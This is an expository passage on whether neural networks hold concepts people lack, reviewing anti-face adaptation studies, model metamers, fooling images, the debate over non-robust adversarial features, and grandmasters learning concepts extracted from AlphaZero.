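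David Leopold, Alice O'Toole, Thomas Vetter and Volker Blanz published the best-known test of anti-faces in people in 2001. They built a face space from three-dimensional scans of 200 people and taught nine observers to name four of the faces: Adam, Jim, John and Henry. The observers averaged about twenty hour-long sessions each. The University of Siegen's *Aftereffects in Perception of Faces* illustrates the test.

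The observers saw weakened versions of the four faces, each for a fifth of a second, and named the original that each version most resembled. They reached threshold, roughly halfway between guessing and perfect performance, when a face was 11% of the way from the average to the original. When they saw the average face itself, they could only guess, so each name had a 25% chance of being chosen.

Leopold and colleagues then showed an anti-face for five seconds before each test. It was 80% as far from the average as the original face was. After seeing anti-Adam, for example, observers tended to see the average face as Adam. Across all four faces, they gave the average face the matching name more than 60% of the time. The threshold moved from 11% of the distance between the average and the original to about 1.5% on the other side of the average, so observers could see Adam in a face that was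 very slightly anti-Adam.

The effect depended on which anti-face they saw. Anti-Jim made weak versions of Adam harder to recognise, and looking at the average face moved the threshold by only 2.4%. The effect persisted when eye movements shifted the image by six degrees on the retina, so a simple afterimage cannot explain it. Eight people with less than an hour's experience of the faces gave the matching name for the average face 45% of the time. The review *Face Adaptation Effects* reports that several later studies replicated the effect.

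The observers had to choose one of four names, with no option to answer "nobody", so a small push towards Adam may have been enough to produce that answer. The change in what they saw may therefore have been smaller than the 60% suggests. But the forced choice doesn't explain why each anti-face pushed people towards its own original.

The observers did not know they were looking at opposites. Anti-faces looked like other people. Leopold and colleagues mixed in anti-faces that matched none of the four names, so that nobody would learn the pairs. They afterwards confirmed that seven of the nine observers had not worked out the pairs, but the other two were no longer available.

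This makes it harder to interpret people's failure to predict which images inhibit a classifier's later features. Someone who has just met Adam might be just as bad at picking anti-Adam out of a line-up, even though anti-Adam changes what that person sees. Failing to recognise an opposite is therefore weak evidence that human vision has no such opposites.

### One average face or many stored faces?

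The usual explanation of the anti-face effect is that the visual system codes each face by how it differs from an average, or norm. Looking at anti-Adam for five seconds temporarily weakens the response to the ways anti-Adam differs from that average, so the average face then seems to differ in the opposite direction, towards Adam.

In the rival account, which has no norm, people recognise a face by its similarity to many stored faces, called exemplars. Suppose the average face activates ten stored faces on Adam's side and ten on anti-Adam's side equally strongly. If looking at anti-Adam cuts the response of the second ten by 40%, the balance becomes 10 to 6 and the average face looks more like Adam, even though no average is stored.

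Rhodes and Jeffery tried to separate the two accounts by comparing anti-faces with control faces that were equally far from the original face but not directly across the average from it. Adapting to an anti-face helped people recognise the original more than adapting to a control face did. Many researchers took this as evidence for a norm.

In *The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects*, Ross and Palmeri (2016) simulated the theories with an exemplar model, a traditional norm model, and a "two-pool" norm model in which opposing groups of units respond to faces on either side of the average. All three reproduced the 2001 result, but the traditional norm model did not reproduce the result of Rhodes and Jeffery, even though that experiment had seemed to favour a norm. The exemplar and two-pool models reproduced both results.

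Part of the difficulty is that most faces are fairly ordinary. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* takes from the psychologist Tim Valentine the point that stored faces become sparser farther from the average. A system that only compares faces with stored examples can therefore behave as if it measured every face from a norm.

Other evidence favours a norm. *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity* cites studies in which more extreme anti-faces had larger effects, and brain measurements in people and monkeys that also support a norm. Jeffery, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, found that the effect rose sharply and then levelled off as the adapting face became more extreme. If each unit responded only to a narrow range of faces, a very extreme face should barely affect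 the units that respond to the average. The researchers also found that alternating between opposite faces widened the range that people accepted as average, while looking at the average face narrowed it. They concluded that there are three channels, one tuned to the average face.

If the results hold up, they rule out narrowly tuned exemplars and the two-pool model, but they may not rule out every exemplar model. Ross and Palmeri argue that exemplars in a high-dimensional space can respond to a broad range of faces and still distinguish them.

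Research on facial age has produced a similar dispute. A norm account predicts that looking at an old face makes all faces seem younger, while an exemplar account predicts that the faces close to the one just seen change most. *Adding Years to Your Life (or at Least Looking Like It)* found roughly uniform shifts after young and old faces and little effect after middle-aged ones, and took this as support for a norm. *Facial Age Aftereffects Provide Some Evidence for Local Repulsion* (Storrs, 2015) objects that the study fitted only a straight line to its data, and that a curve in which faces shift away from the age just seen fits as well or better. The original team defended the norm account in *Model Fitting Versus Curve Fitting*.

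On the norm account, the visual system measures every face against the average, so it uses both a direction and its reverse to represent faces. On the exemplar account, anti-Adam has his effect only because of where he lies among the faces a person has seen. He would then be a by-product, as many of the networks' opposites may be, though he does change what people see.

### Opposites beyond faces

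Things other than faces also produce aftereffects of this kind. *A unified coding strategy for processing faces and voices* gives the familiar example of a white screen that looks red after someone stares at green, and reports evidence that people also code voices relative to a norm. Ross and Palmeri note that a few seconds of adaptation can also bias how people see bodies and objects. Looking at a line distorts the appearance of a circle flashed immediately afterwards.

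However, these effects occur within one kind of thing, where an average makes sense. Leopold and colleagues matched each point on one scanned face with the corresponding point on the others, so they averaged noses with noses and chins with chins. Cats have corresponding parts too, so a researcher could build an average cat, reflect a particular tabby through it, and repeat the experiment with the resulting anti-tabby. But finding the opposite of cats in general requires an average of all kinds of things, and a cat and a bowl of guacamole have no parts to match up.

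A direct test would use the networks' own pictures. People could look at BigGAN's negated tabby for five seconds, then briefly see a blurred image that could be a cat or a fox and say which it is. If they answered "cat" more often than after an equally strange picture made from another category, human vision would also treat the negated tabby as something like the opposite of a cat. The comparison picture matters because any unusual image might change people's answers by tiring or distracting them.

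"Alien" is too strong a word for StyleGAN's anti-faces, because people respond to opposites built in the same way and can name the separate changes. StyleGAN's anti-faces may not exactly match those of human vision, since it learned its space from photographs rather than scans. The word is also too strong for GoogLeNet's dogs, because anyone can follow their contrasts. It might still suit the tower that came from guacamole or the insects that came from a piano, if a network turned out to use those groupings.

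## What else do image networks group together that people do not?

Stronger evidence for alien concepts comes from experiments that start with something a network demonstrably does. In some, researchers look for pictures that the network treats as the same although people see no resemblance between them. In others, they look for patterns that people cannot see but that help the network classify ordinary photographs.

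### Noise that a classifier treats as a photograph

Every classifier has to ignore some differences. Two photographs of a cat in different light differ at almost every pixel, and a network that recognises both must treat them alike at some layer. Suppose a layer received two numbers and passed on only their sum. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) would both become 4, and no later layer could distinguish them. We can therefore ask whether a network ignores the same differences people do.

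Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with model metamers, artificial inputs that a network represents almost exactly as it represents a natural one. They recorded a network's response to a photograph at a chosen layer, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same response at that layer. The search is similar to the one that lowers a class score, but its target is the network's representation of a real photograph.

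To be accepted, a metamer had to match the photograph much more closely than random pairs of training images matched each other, by three measures. The network also had to give it the same label as the photograph.

If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would still recognise its metamers. Participants briefly saw a photograph or a metamer and chose one of 16 categories, so a random guess was right about 6% of the time. Twenty-two people judged metamers from five networks trained on ImageNet, and another 21 judged metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets.

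In all ten networks, metamers from the early layers closely resembled the original photographs, but people's recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance by the last ones. The networks still classified the metamers as well as they classified the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern, so there was no sign that people consistently saw some other object in them.

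People could also barely recognise the late metamers of four networks trained without category labels, which had learned by matching different views of the same picture. Classifiers tend to rely on texture more than people do, but training two networks to depend more on shape did not make their metamers easier to recognise. Feather and colleagues found the same decline in two speech-recognition networks, using a test in which people picked the word they heard from 793 options.

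### Groupings that belong to one network

When Feather and colleagues showed other networks late-layer metamers from ResNet50, a widely used classifier, those networks, like people, usually failed to recognise them. Across 219 layers from many vision networks, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks did. Much of the gap between people and any one network therefore comes from that network's own peculiarities rather than from something all networks share.

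A late metamer meets the conditions for a concept better than an opposite does, because a real photograph produces almost the same representation, and later layers use that representation, which determines the label. But the noise, which is the foreign part of the grouping, would never appear among ordinary photographs, and another network would not group it with the cat. The grouping is real, but it may not be useful to the network.

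Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. In this training, a program repeatedly finds small changes to pictures that would mislead the network, and the network learns to label the changed pictures correctly. Feather and colleagues tested five vision networks trained this way, and people recognised metamers from these networks significantly better than metamers from standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Other networks also recognised the metamers better, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiar groupings instead of replacing them with new ones.

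Adversarial training does not remove all of these groupings. Metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the 16-way choice probably overstated how recognisable they were, since a badly distorted picture can still contain enough clues to rule out most options. Resistance to small changes also doesn't fully explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31).

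Feather and colleagues avoided the smoothing that makes opposites easier to interpret, because it can hide the differences they wanted to measure. When they added smoothing to the search for one standard network, people recognised the metamers better, though not as well as those from an adversarially trained network. This is another reason to suspect that GoogLeNet's opposites look familiar partly because of the smoothing.

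People might have peculiar groupings of their own. Feather and colleagues could not check this because their method needs access to every response inside the system. They argue that such groupings are avoidable, since changes to a network's training and design reduced them. But human brains could still have such groupings even if a recognition system doesn't need them. *MAME* addresses the question with a method that uses people's feedback to explore metamers.

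### Confident labels for unrecognisable patterns

An earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), describes "fooling images", pictures that a classifier labels with high confidence but people cannot recognise. The classifier was AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. A program stored the best picture it had found for each of the 1,000 categories. It repeatedly picked a stored picture, changed it at random, and gave the result to AlexNet. The new picture replaced the stored one in any category where AlexNet gave it a higher probability.

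When the program changed individual pixels, the pictures looked like television static. After 20,000 generations AlexNet's median confidence was only 21.59%, but for 45 categories the program had found pictures that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. A second version changed formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour. These formulas tend to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. AlexNet's median confidence in the resulting pictures reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and for many pictures it exceeded 99.99%.

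These probabilities are less impressive than they sound, because they only compare the categories with each other, and AlexNet has no "none of these" category. If 999 categories scored 0 and one scored 11.5, that category would have a probability of about 99%, even if the picture looked nothing like a typical member of it.

The patterned images often had some connection with their labels. The baseball image had red stitching on a white background, the starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the remote control image had a grid of buttons. The search only had to produce features that distinguish one category from the other 999, so it could leave out the rest of the object. In many images, removing some repeated elements slightly lowered the probability AlexNet gave the label. Extra buttons apparently raised its confidence in "remote control", even when no real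 remote could have so many.

Dogs and cats were among the hardest categories to fake. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have been harder to fool because it was trained on many pictures of these animals, or that it may be hard to make a picture that scores highly for one breed without also scoring highly for similar ones. Having so many similar breeds among the categories may also explain why GoogLeNet's opposites of dogs were other dogs.

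Two different networks classified some fooling images with at least 99.99% confidence, while other images fooled only the network used to make them. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with the fooling images as an extra category, but new images still fooled it after many rounds of retraining. These results are now mainly of historical interest. AlexNet's top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of ordinary test photographs, so it is a poor guide to newer classifiers.

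### Can people guess the labels?

A fooling image often makes more sense once someone knows its label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out the label themselves. They showed 200 people 48 of the patterned images, each with AlexNet's label and a label from another image, and asked which label was the machine's. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

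Zhou and Firestone then made the task harder. In one experiment, people chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. In another, they chose from all 48 labels at once. Another group said what each picture showed, without being asked to think like a machine. Other experiments used static, or handwritten digits with a few pixels changed so that a classifier misread them.

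In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's results. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated how often participants agreed with it on average.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
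|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Say what the picture is, from 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match static to a label, from 8 pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 options | 89% | 16% | 11% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Random guessing would give an average of one match in 48 pictures, so anyone with just two matches counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would reach about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people who did the 48-label tasks agreed with AlexNet on even half of the pictures.

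Even so, 10% is nearly five times chance. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few pictures accounted for much of the agreement above chance. For example, the picture that AlexNet labelled as a chain-link fence did look like one. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures.

They suspected that people were using broad clues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. To test this, they took ten of the pictures and offered alternative labels that fit the same clues. One picture showed a fluorescent orange curve that AlexNet labelled as a volcano, so the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement with the network was 28.5%, barely above the chance level of 25%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random labels.

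The later experiments used alternative labels picked by eye to suit each picture, which made people less likely to agree with AlexNet. But AlexNet also had those labels available and still gave its own choice a probability above 99%. The original experiments show that AlexNet's labels are not arbitrary, but the later ones show that people often get only a general hint from a picture that AlexNet assigns to one of a thousand categories.

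Dujmović and colleagues made their own static images for AlexNet and another classifier, ResNet-18, and asked people which of three images contained an object from a given category. People agreed with the classifiers at chance level overall, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

Dujmović and colleagues also chose 20 pictures that at least nine of ten classifiers labelled the same way, because each network might have been reacting to its own peculiarities, as with late metamers. People still chose that label less often than chance when the alternative labels fitted the picture well. Two networks picked at random agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. People agreed with each other more than with the networks.

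This is better evidence for an alien concept than a late metamer is, because several networks respond alike and people do not. But the test is selective, because the experimenters chose pictures that the networks agreed on, and the classifiers all used the same 1,000 ImageNet categories. It also doesn't show that the networks use the same patterns when they classify ordinary photographs.

### Training a network on labels that look wrong

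*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tests whether patterns that people cannot see help networks classify ordinary photographs. In the paper, a feature is useful if it tends to occur with the right label. A useful feature is non-robust if small, well-chosen changes to the pictures can make it indicate the wrong label.

Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the value of a feature in picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is also robust if the average is still zero or higher after someone makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture.

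Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each pixel also varies randomly and independently by about 0.1, one pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the random variation to about 0.001, so the average separates cats from dogs almost perfectly. Darkening every pixel in a cat picture by 0.02 gives it the average expected of a dog picture, although a person would barely notice the change.

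A real network's features are more complicated, and a person cannot look for them directly. Ilyas and colleagues therefore tested whether a new network could learn from them without help from the visible content. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

They first trained an ordinary classifier. They then altered each training photograph very slightly so that the classifier put it in a different category, and they used that category as its new label. A picture that still looked like a cat to a person might now be labeled "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on only the altered pictures, with their apparently wrong labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

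In one version of the experiment, the new labels were random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that every cat might be labeled "deer" and every dog "frog".

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

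The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned only from visible shapes would call every ordinary cat a deer and get nothing right. Random guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. The new network got 43.7%, so it must have learned patterns in the tiny changes that also occur in real photographs of deer.

Ordinary photographs contain this pattern, a network can use it to classify them, and people do not notice it. The opposites did not clearly meet these conditions. The experiment suggests that when a classifier makes a mistake like labeling an apple as a toaster, the cause is at least sometimes a feature that usually gives the right answer.

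Different networks can learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five different designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial pictures made for the original classifier. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that shared features would explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training sets.

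### Could something else explain the result?

The altered pictures might still have contained some visible features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features, which are features known to resist small changes. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the pictures with random labels, so some of the success in that version came from robust features. After training on the pictures with labels set by a rule, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result from the rule-based labels is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result from the random labels.

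The labels themselves may also pass on what the first classifier has learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a classifier briefly on CIFAR-10, kept the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers, without altering the pictures. A new network trained only on these mislabelled photographs still classified 49.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

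Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images have no hidden changes. Ilyas and colleagues reply that his first classifier may have linked green backgrounds with frogs, so it would have labeled a horse on grass as a frog. A second network could learn the link from that mistake and use it on real frogs. But a visible clue like this cannot easily explain the version of the experiment with labels set by a rule, where every picture gets its new label whether or not it resembles the new category.

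In another experiment, Wallace used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothes. It might label a dress "8", for example. A new network trained on those labels reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits, which shows that the labels carried a lot of information about the first classifier. But a network can pass on useful features this way only if it has them, so the result doesn't by itself show that the hidden features are useless.

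Some adversarial changes do seem to be useless. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for small changes that fool one classifier but not ten similar ones. In one set of tests, ordinary adversarial pictures transferred to a newly trained network 52.1% of the time, while his transferred only 0.8% of the time. He then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with his own altered pictures. A network trained on them got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, and 75.9% of the time it gave the label that the rule had assigned to the visible object.

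Even with ordinary adversarial changes, Nakkiran's results were less striking than the original results. In the same set of tests, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of photographs and the rule's label for 40.4%, so it relied more on visible features than on hidden ones. In a second set, with a different limit on the changes, it gave the correct label for 33.2% and the rule's label for 27.3%. Hidden features contributed in both sets, but how much a network relies on them depends on how the experimenter alters the pictures.

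Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of change exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the proportion of each. They trained four more copies of each classifier from different random starting points, then checked how much an altered picture changed the copies' average output. If the output changed about as much as it would for a real change of category, the alteration had probably changed a feature of the data. If the output hardly changed, the alteration had probably exploited a fault in one network.

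When the changes to a picture were very small, many successful attacks exploited faults. Above a certain size of change, most attacks altered features that the copies shared. Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, like those used in training, to the adversarial pictures. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept their false label about 95% of the time. Pictures designed not to transfer lost theirs, and about 86% of them went back to their correct label.

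Adversarially trained networks resisted the attacks based on faults especially well. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that the same training removes some of a network's peculiar groupings. Crawford and colleagues warn that there is probably no sharp line between faults and features. They tested only small ResNets, on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. As of 2026, their results support the distinction, but they do not show how large models that handle both text and images group their inputs.

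### Useful for which kind of network?

Ilyas and colleagues tested only networks that learn from category labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn in other ways. They tested networks that learn to match altered versions of the same picture, networks that learn to fill in missing patches, and diffusion models.

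They made one set of pictures with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones. After training each network on a set, they trained a simple classifier on its representations and measured the accuracy. They divided this by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures, so a value of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 categories, non-robust features scored 0.645 with a network that learned from labels but only 0.141 with the diffusion model. Robust features scored 0.880 with the first and 0.861 with the second. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning rather than generally useful features. They also found that adversarial pictures made for one way of learning rarely worked on another.

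This weakens the idea that networks in general detect real patterns that people miss. It doesn't show that the patterns are absent from photographs, because the network in the original experiment used them to classify photographs outside its training set. Li and colleagues also extracted the features from classifiers trained on labels, so it isn't surprising that the features worked best for such classifiers. Diffusion models may have non-robust features of their own, which this method would not find.

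People may also be slightly sensitive to such patterns. Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds. They were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the picture had been altered to push a classifier towards "dog", though their accuracy fell by less than 10%. People may therefore be affected by some features they could not describe, much as anti-Adam affected observers who did not recognise him as an opposite.

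### Unnamed pictures and unusual combinations

Image generators can also produce things that have no name. A generator can make pictures from more points than any list of prompts covers. Wolfram started from "a cat in a party hat" and explored beyond the familiar points. He modified the generator because engineers normally train it to produce what people would expect.

The pictures can show that a generator can make images we have no words for, but an unnamed region of its range need not be a category. To find out whether such a region contains a concept, an experimenter could take many pictures from it and from the regions around it, train a second network on half of them, and test whether it can sort the rest by region. Success would show only that the pictures share some pattern. For that pattern to be a concept, the original generator would also have to use it for something, such as drawing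 ordinary cats.

*Alien Recombination* (Hernandez, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a way to find unusual combinations of familiar concepts. A model trained on concepts from WikiArt, a large online collection of artworks, takes a concept such as "insect" and suggests others that could go with it in a work of art. A method called Alien sampling then ranks the combinations by how well they suit art and how unlikely people are to think of them, and an image generator draws the highest-ranked ones.

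In this method, an "alien" combination is one that people are unlikely to think of, even if they would easily understand it. Suppose the method produced a combination of an insect, a cathedral and a shipping forecast. Few artists would have thought of putting these together, but everyone knows what each one is, and a person could describe the picture or draw another. Just 1,000 familiar concepts make about 166 million possible groups of three, so people could know every concept and still overlook nearly all the groups.

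It is less clear whether the unclassifiable pets made with adaptive negative prompts show an alien concept. People can see that they are pets. They may only combine familiar parts such as fur, fins and wings, or they may also contain something people have no ready word for.

### How strong is this evidence compared with opposites?

| Evidence | Does the pattern help with ordinary photographs? | Do separate networks share it? |
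|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Yes, for classifiers trained on labels | Often |
| Late-layer metamers | The noise itself probably does not | Rarely |
| Fooling images | Some recognisable parts probably do | Sometimes |
| Wolfram's unnamed pictures | Unknown | Unknown |
| BigGAN's and GoogLeNet's opposites | Unknown | Unknown |

Non-robust features are the best evidence that networks group images in ways people do not, because a new network learned them and then used them on photographs it had not seen. They show that an alien feature can be invisible to people in an ordinary photograph, such as one of a deer. It is also possible for a picture that looks strange to people to contain nothing that the network normally uses.

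Metamers provide strong evidence about individual networks. Feather and colleagues checked each match and tested people on metamers from many networks, and there are no comparable tests of opposites for BigGAN or GoogLeNet. But a metamer shows what a network fails to distinguish, which is not necessarily something it has learned to detect. Fooling images are the most similar to GoogLeNet's opposites, since both come from a search that pushes a category's output to an extreme. They are somewhat stronger evidence than the opposites because they change the network's answer, whereas lowering an already low score may not.

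The method of Ilyas and colleagues could also test opposites. An experimenter could take photographs of many things and make tiny changes that lower GoogLeNet's piano score in half of them and its bonnet score in the other half. The experimenter would then train a new network to tell the two halves apart and have it sort unaltered photographs. If it consistently grouped insects with the photographs whose piano score was lowered, the insects in the piano's opposite would reflect a pattern in real photographs. If it sorted the photographs no better than chance, those insects would look much more like a by-product of the search.

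## Can people learn a concept that only a network had?

People sometimes lack a concept only because nobody has shown it to them. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of cosiness and good company, but an English speaker can pick up the idea from a few examples. Other concepts may be impossible to learn, however good the teaching is. For example, nobody can learn to sort photographs by a pattern too faint to see unless an instrument makes it visible.

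To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can ask people to sort or predict some examples, teach them with the answers, and then test them on new examples they can't have memorised. A comparison group should practise just as much on unrelated examples, since practice alone can raise scores. If the people who studied the concept improve more, they have learned at least part of it. If they don't, the concept may be beyond them, or the lessons may have been too short, so failure doesn't prove that people can't learn it. People's poor guesses at AlexNet's labels for fooling images are even weaker evidence, because they were made without any teaching.

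In the clearest trial so far, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win, and a search then explores possible continuations.

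### Human concepts in chess networks

AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts without being taught them. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for these concepts with linear probes, which are weighted sums trained to predict a known quantity from a network's representation. Some of the quantities came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with formulas for ideas such as king safety. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

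Many of these concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps into its million-step training. After that, the probes' accuracy typically rose from layer to layer through the first half of the network and then levelled off. A few concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, became harder to read again as AlphaZero improved.

A network can differ from a human formula for a reason people already understand. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's estimate of the overall score differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 of these positions where the probe's estimate was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The network had probably taken the next move into account, as any human player would.

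In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for six human concepts, including control of the centre, in a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes reached about 85% accuracy in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy was typically 50–65%, not far above guessing. They conclude that the later layers drift towards "alien" representations. However, a probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined, so low accuracy doesn't reveal what the network represents instead.

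Human concepts may fade in the last layers for simpler reasons. These layers have to choose a move, so they may discard information they no longer need or hold it in a form that a simple probe cannot read. Human concepts also don't fade in every chess network. In the preprint of the AlphaZero study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), vectors for human concepts from the same collection of puzzles still passed 90–92% of tests in AlphaZero's last layers.

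Lomasov and colleagues also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings don't help. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%, but the results table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were also trained only on ordinary positions, so they may have caused the drop instead. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did poorly too, perhaps because 40 positions per concept are too few to train a probe.

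### Extracting concepts that nobody has defined

Schut and colleagues needed a method that did not start from human definitions. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered, and looked for a vector v that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

after every move, where z⁺ is the network's representation of the position in the preferred line and z⁻ is its representation in the worse one. Among the vectors that passed, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which leaves most of its entries at zero. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

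Suppose the network represented each position with three numbers. After one move, the preferred line gives (3, 1, 2) and the worse line gives (1, 2, 2). After the next move, they give (4, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 3). The vector (1, 0, 0), which picks out the first number, passes because that number is higher on the preferred line both times. The second and third numbers would each fail. AlphaZero's layers have up to 16,384 numbers, which allows many vectors to pass a few such comparisons by chance, and most candidates are unlikely to mean much.

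To check the method, the researchers first extracted vectors for known human concepts. Pushing AlphaZero's representation towards one of these vectors helped it solve more puzzles on that theme, so the vectors affected its play. To find new concepts, they started from positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late.

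They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on the rest. Students that studied a concept improved much more on it than students that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering by this test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

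Schut and colleagues then applied a second filter, for novelty. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and ran both sets through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

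The novelty filter measures only what happens in human games, so a concept that passes it is unusual in human play but not necessarily unknown to people. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

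| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be at least eight rises about 5% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for any whole-number changes that fit these results, so the gain is less certain than they report.

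The design also cannot separate learning a concept from getting used to the task. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. The new puzzles could also have been easier by chance. The researchers compared concept lessons with random lessons for the student network but describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. They could have had two players study one concept and two study another, then tested all four on both.

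But the scores may understate what the players learned. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles but then chose a different one.

One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on a concept that combined better placement of pieces with limits on the opponent's plans, and later solved two of four. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This left Black's pawn one square further forward, which weakened the king's defence. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

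Other lessons were less successful. One concept involved gaining space while having less material (the total value of a player's pieces) than the opponent. A player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but in a later puzzle rejected the right move because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that teaching this concept may take more examples.

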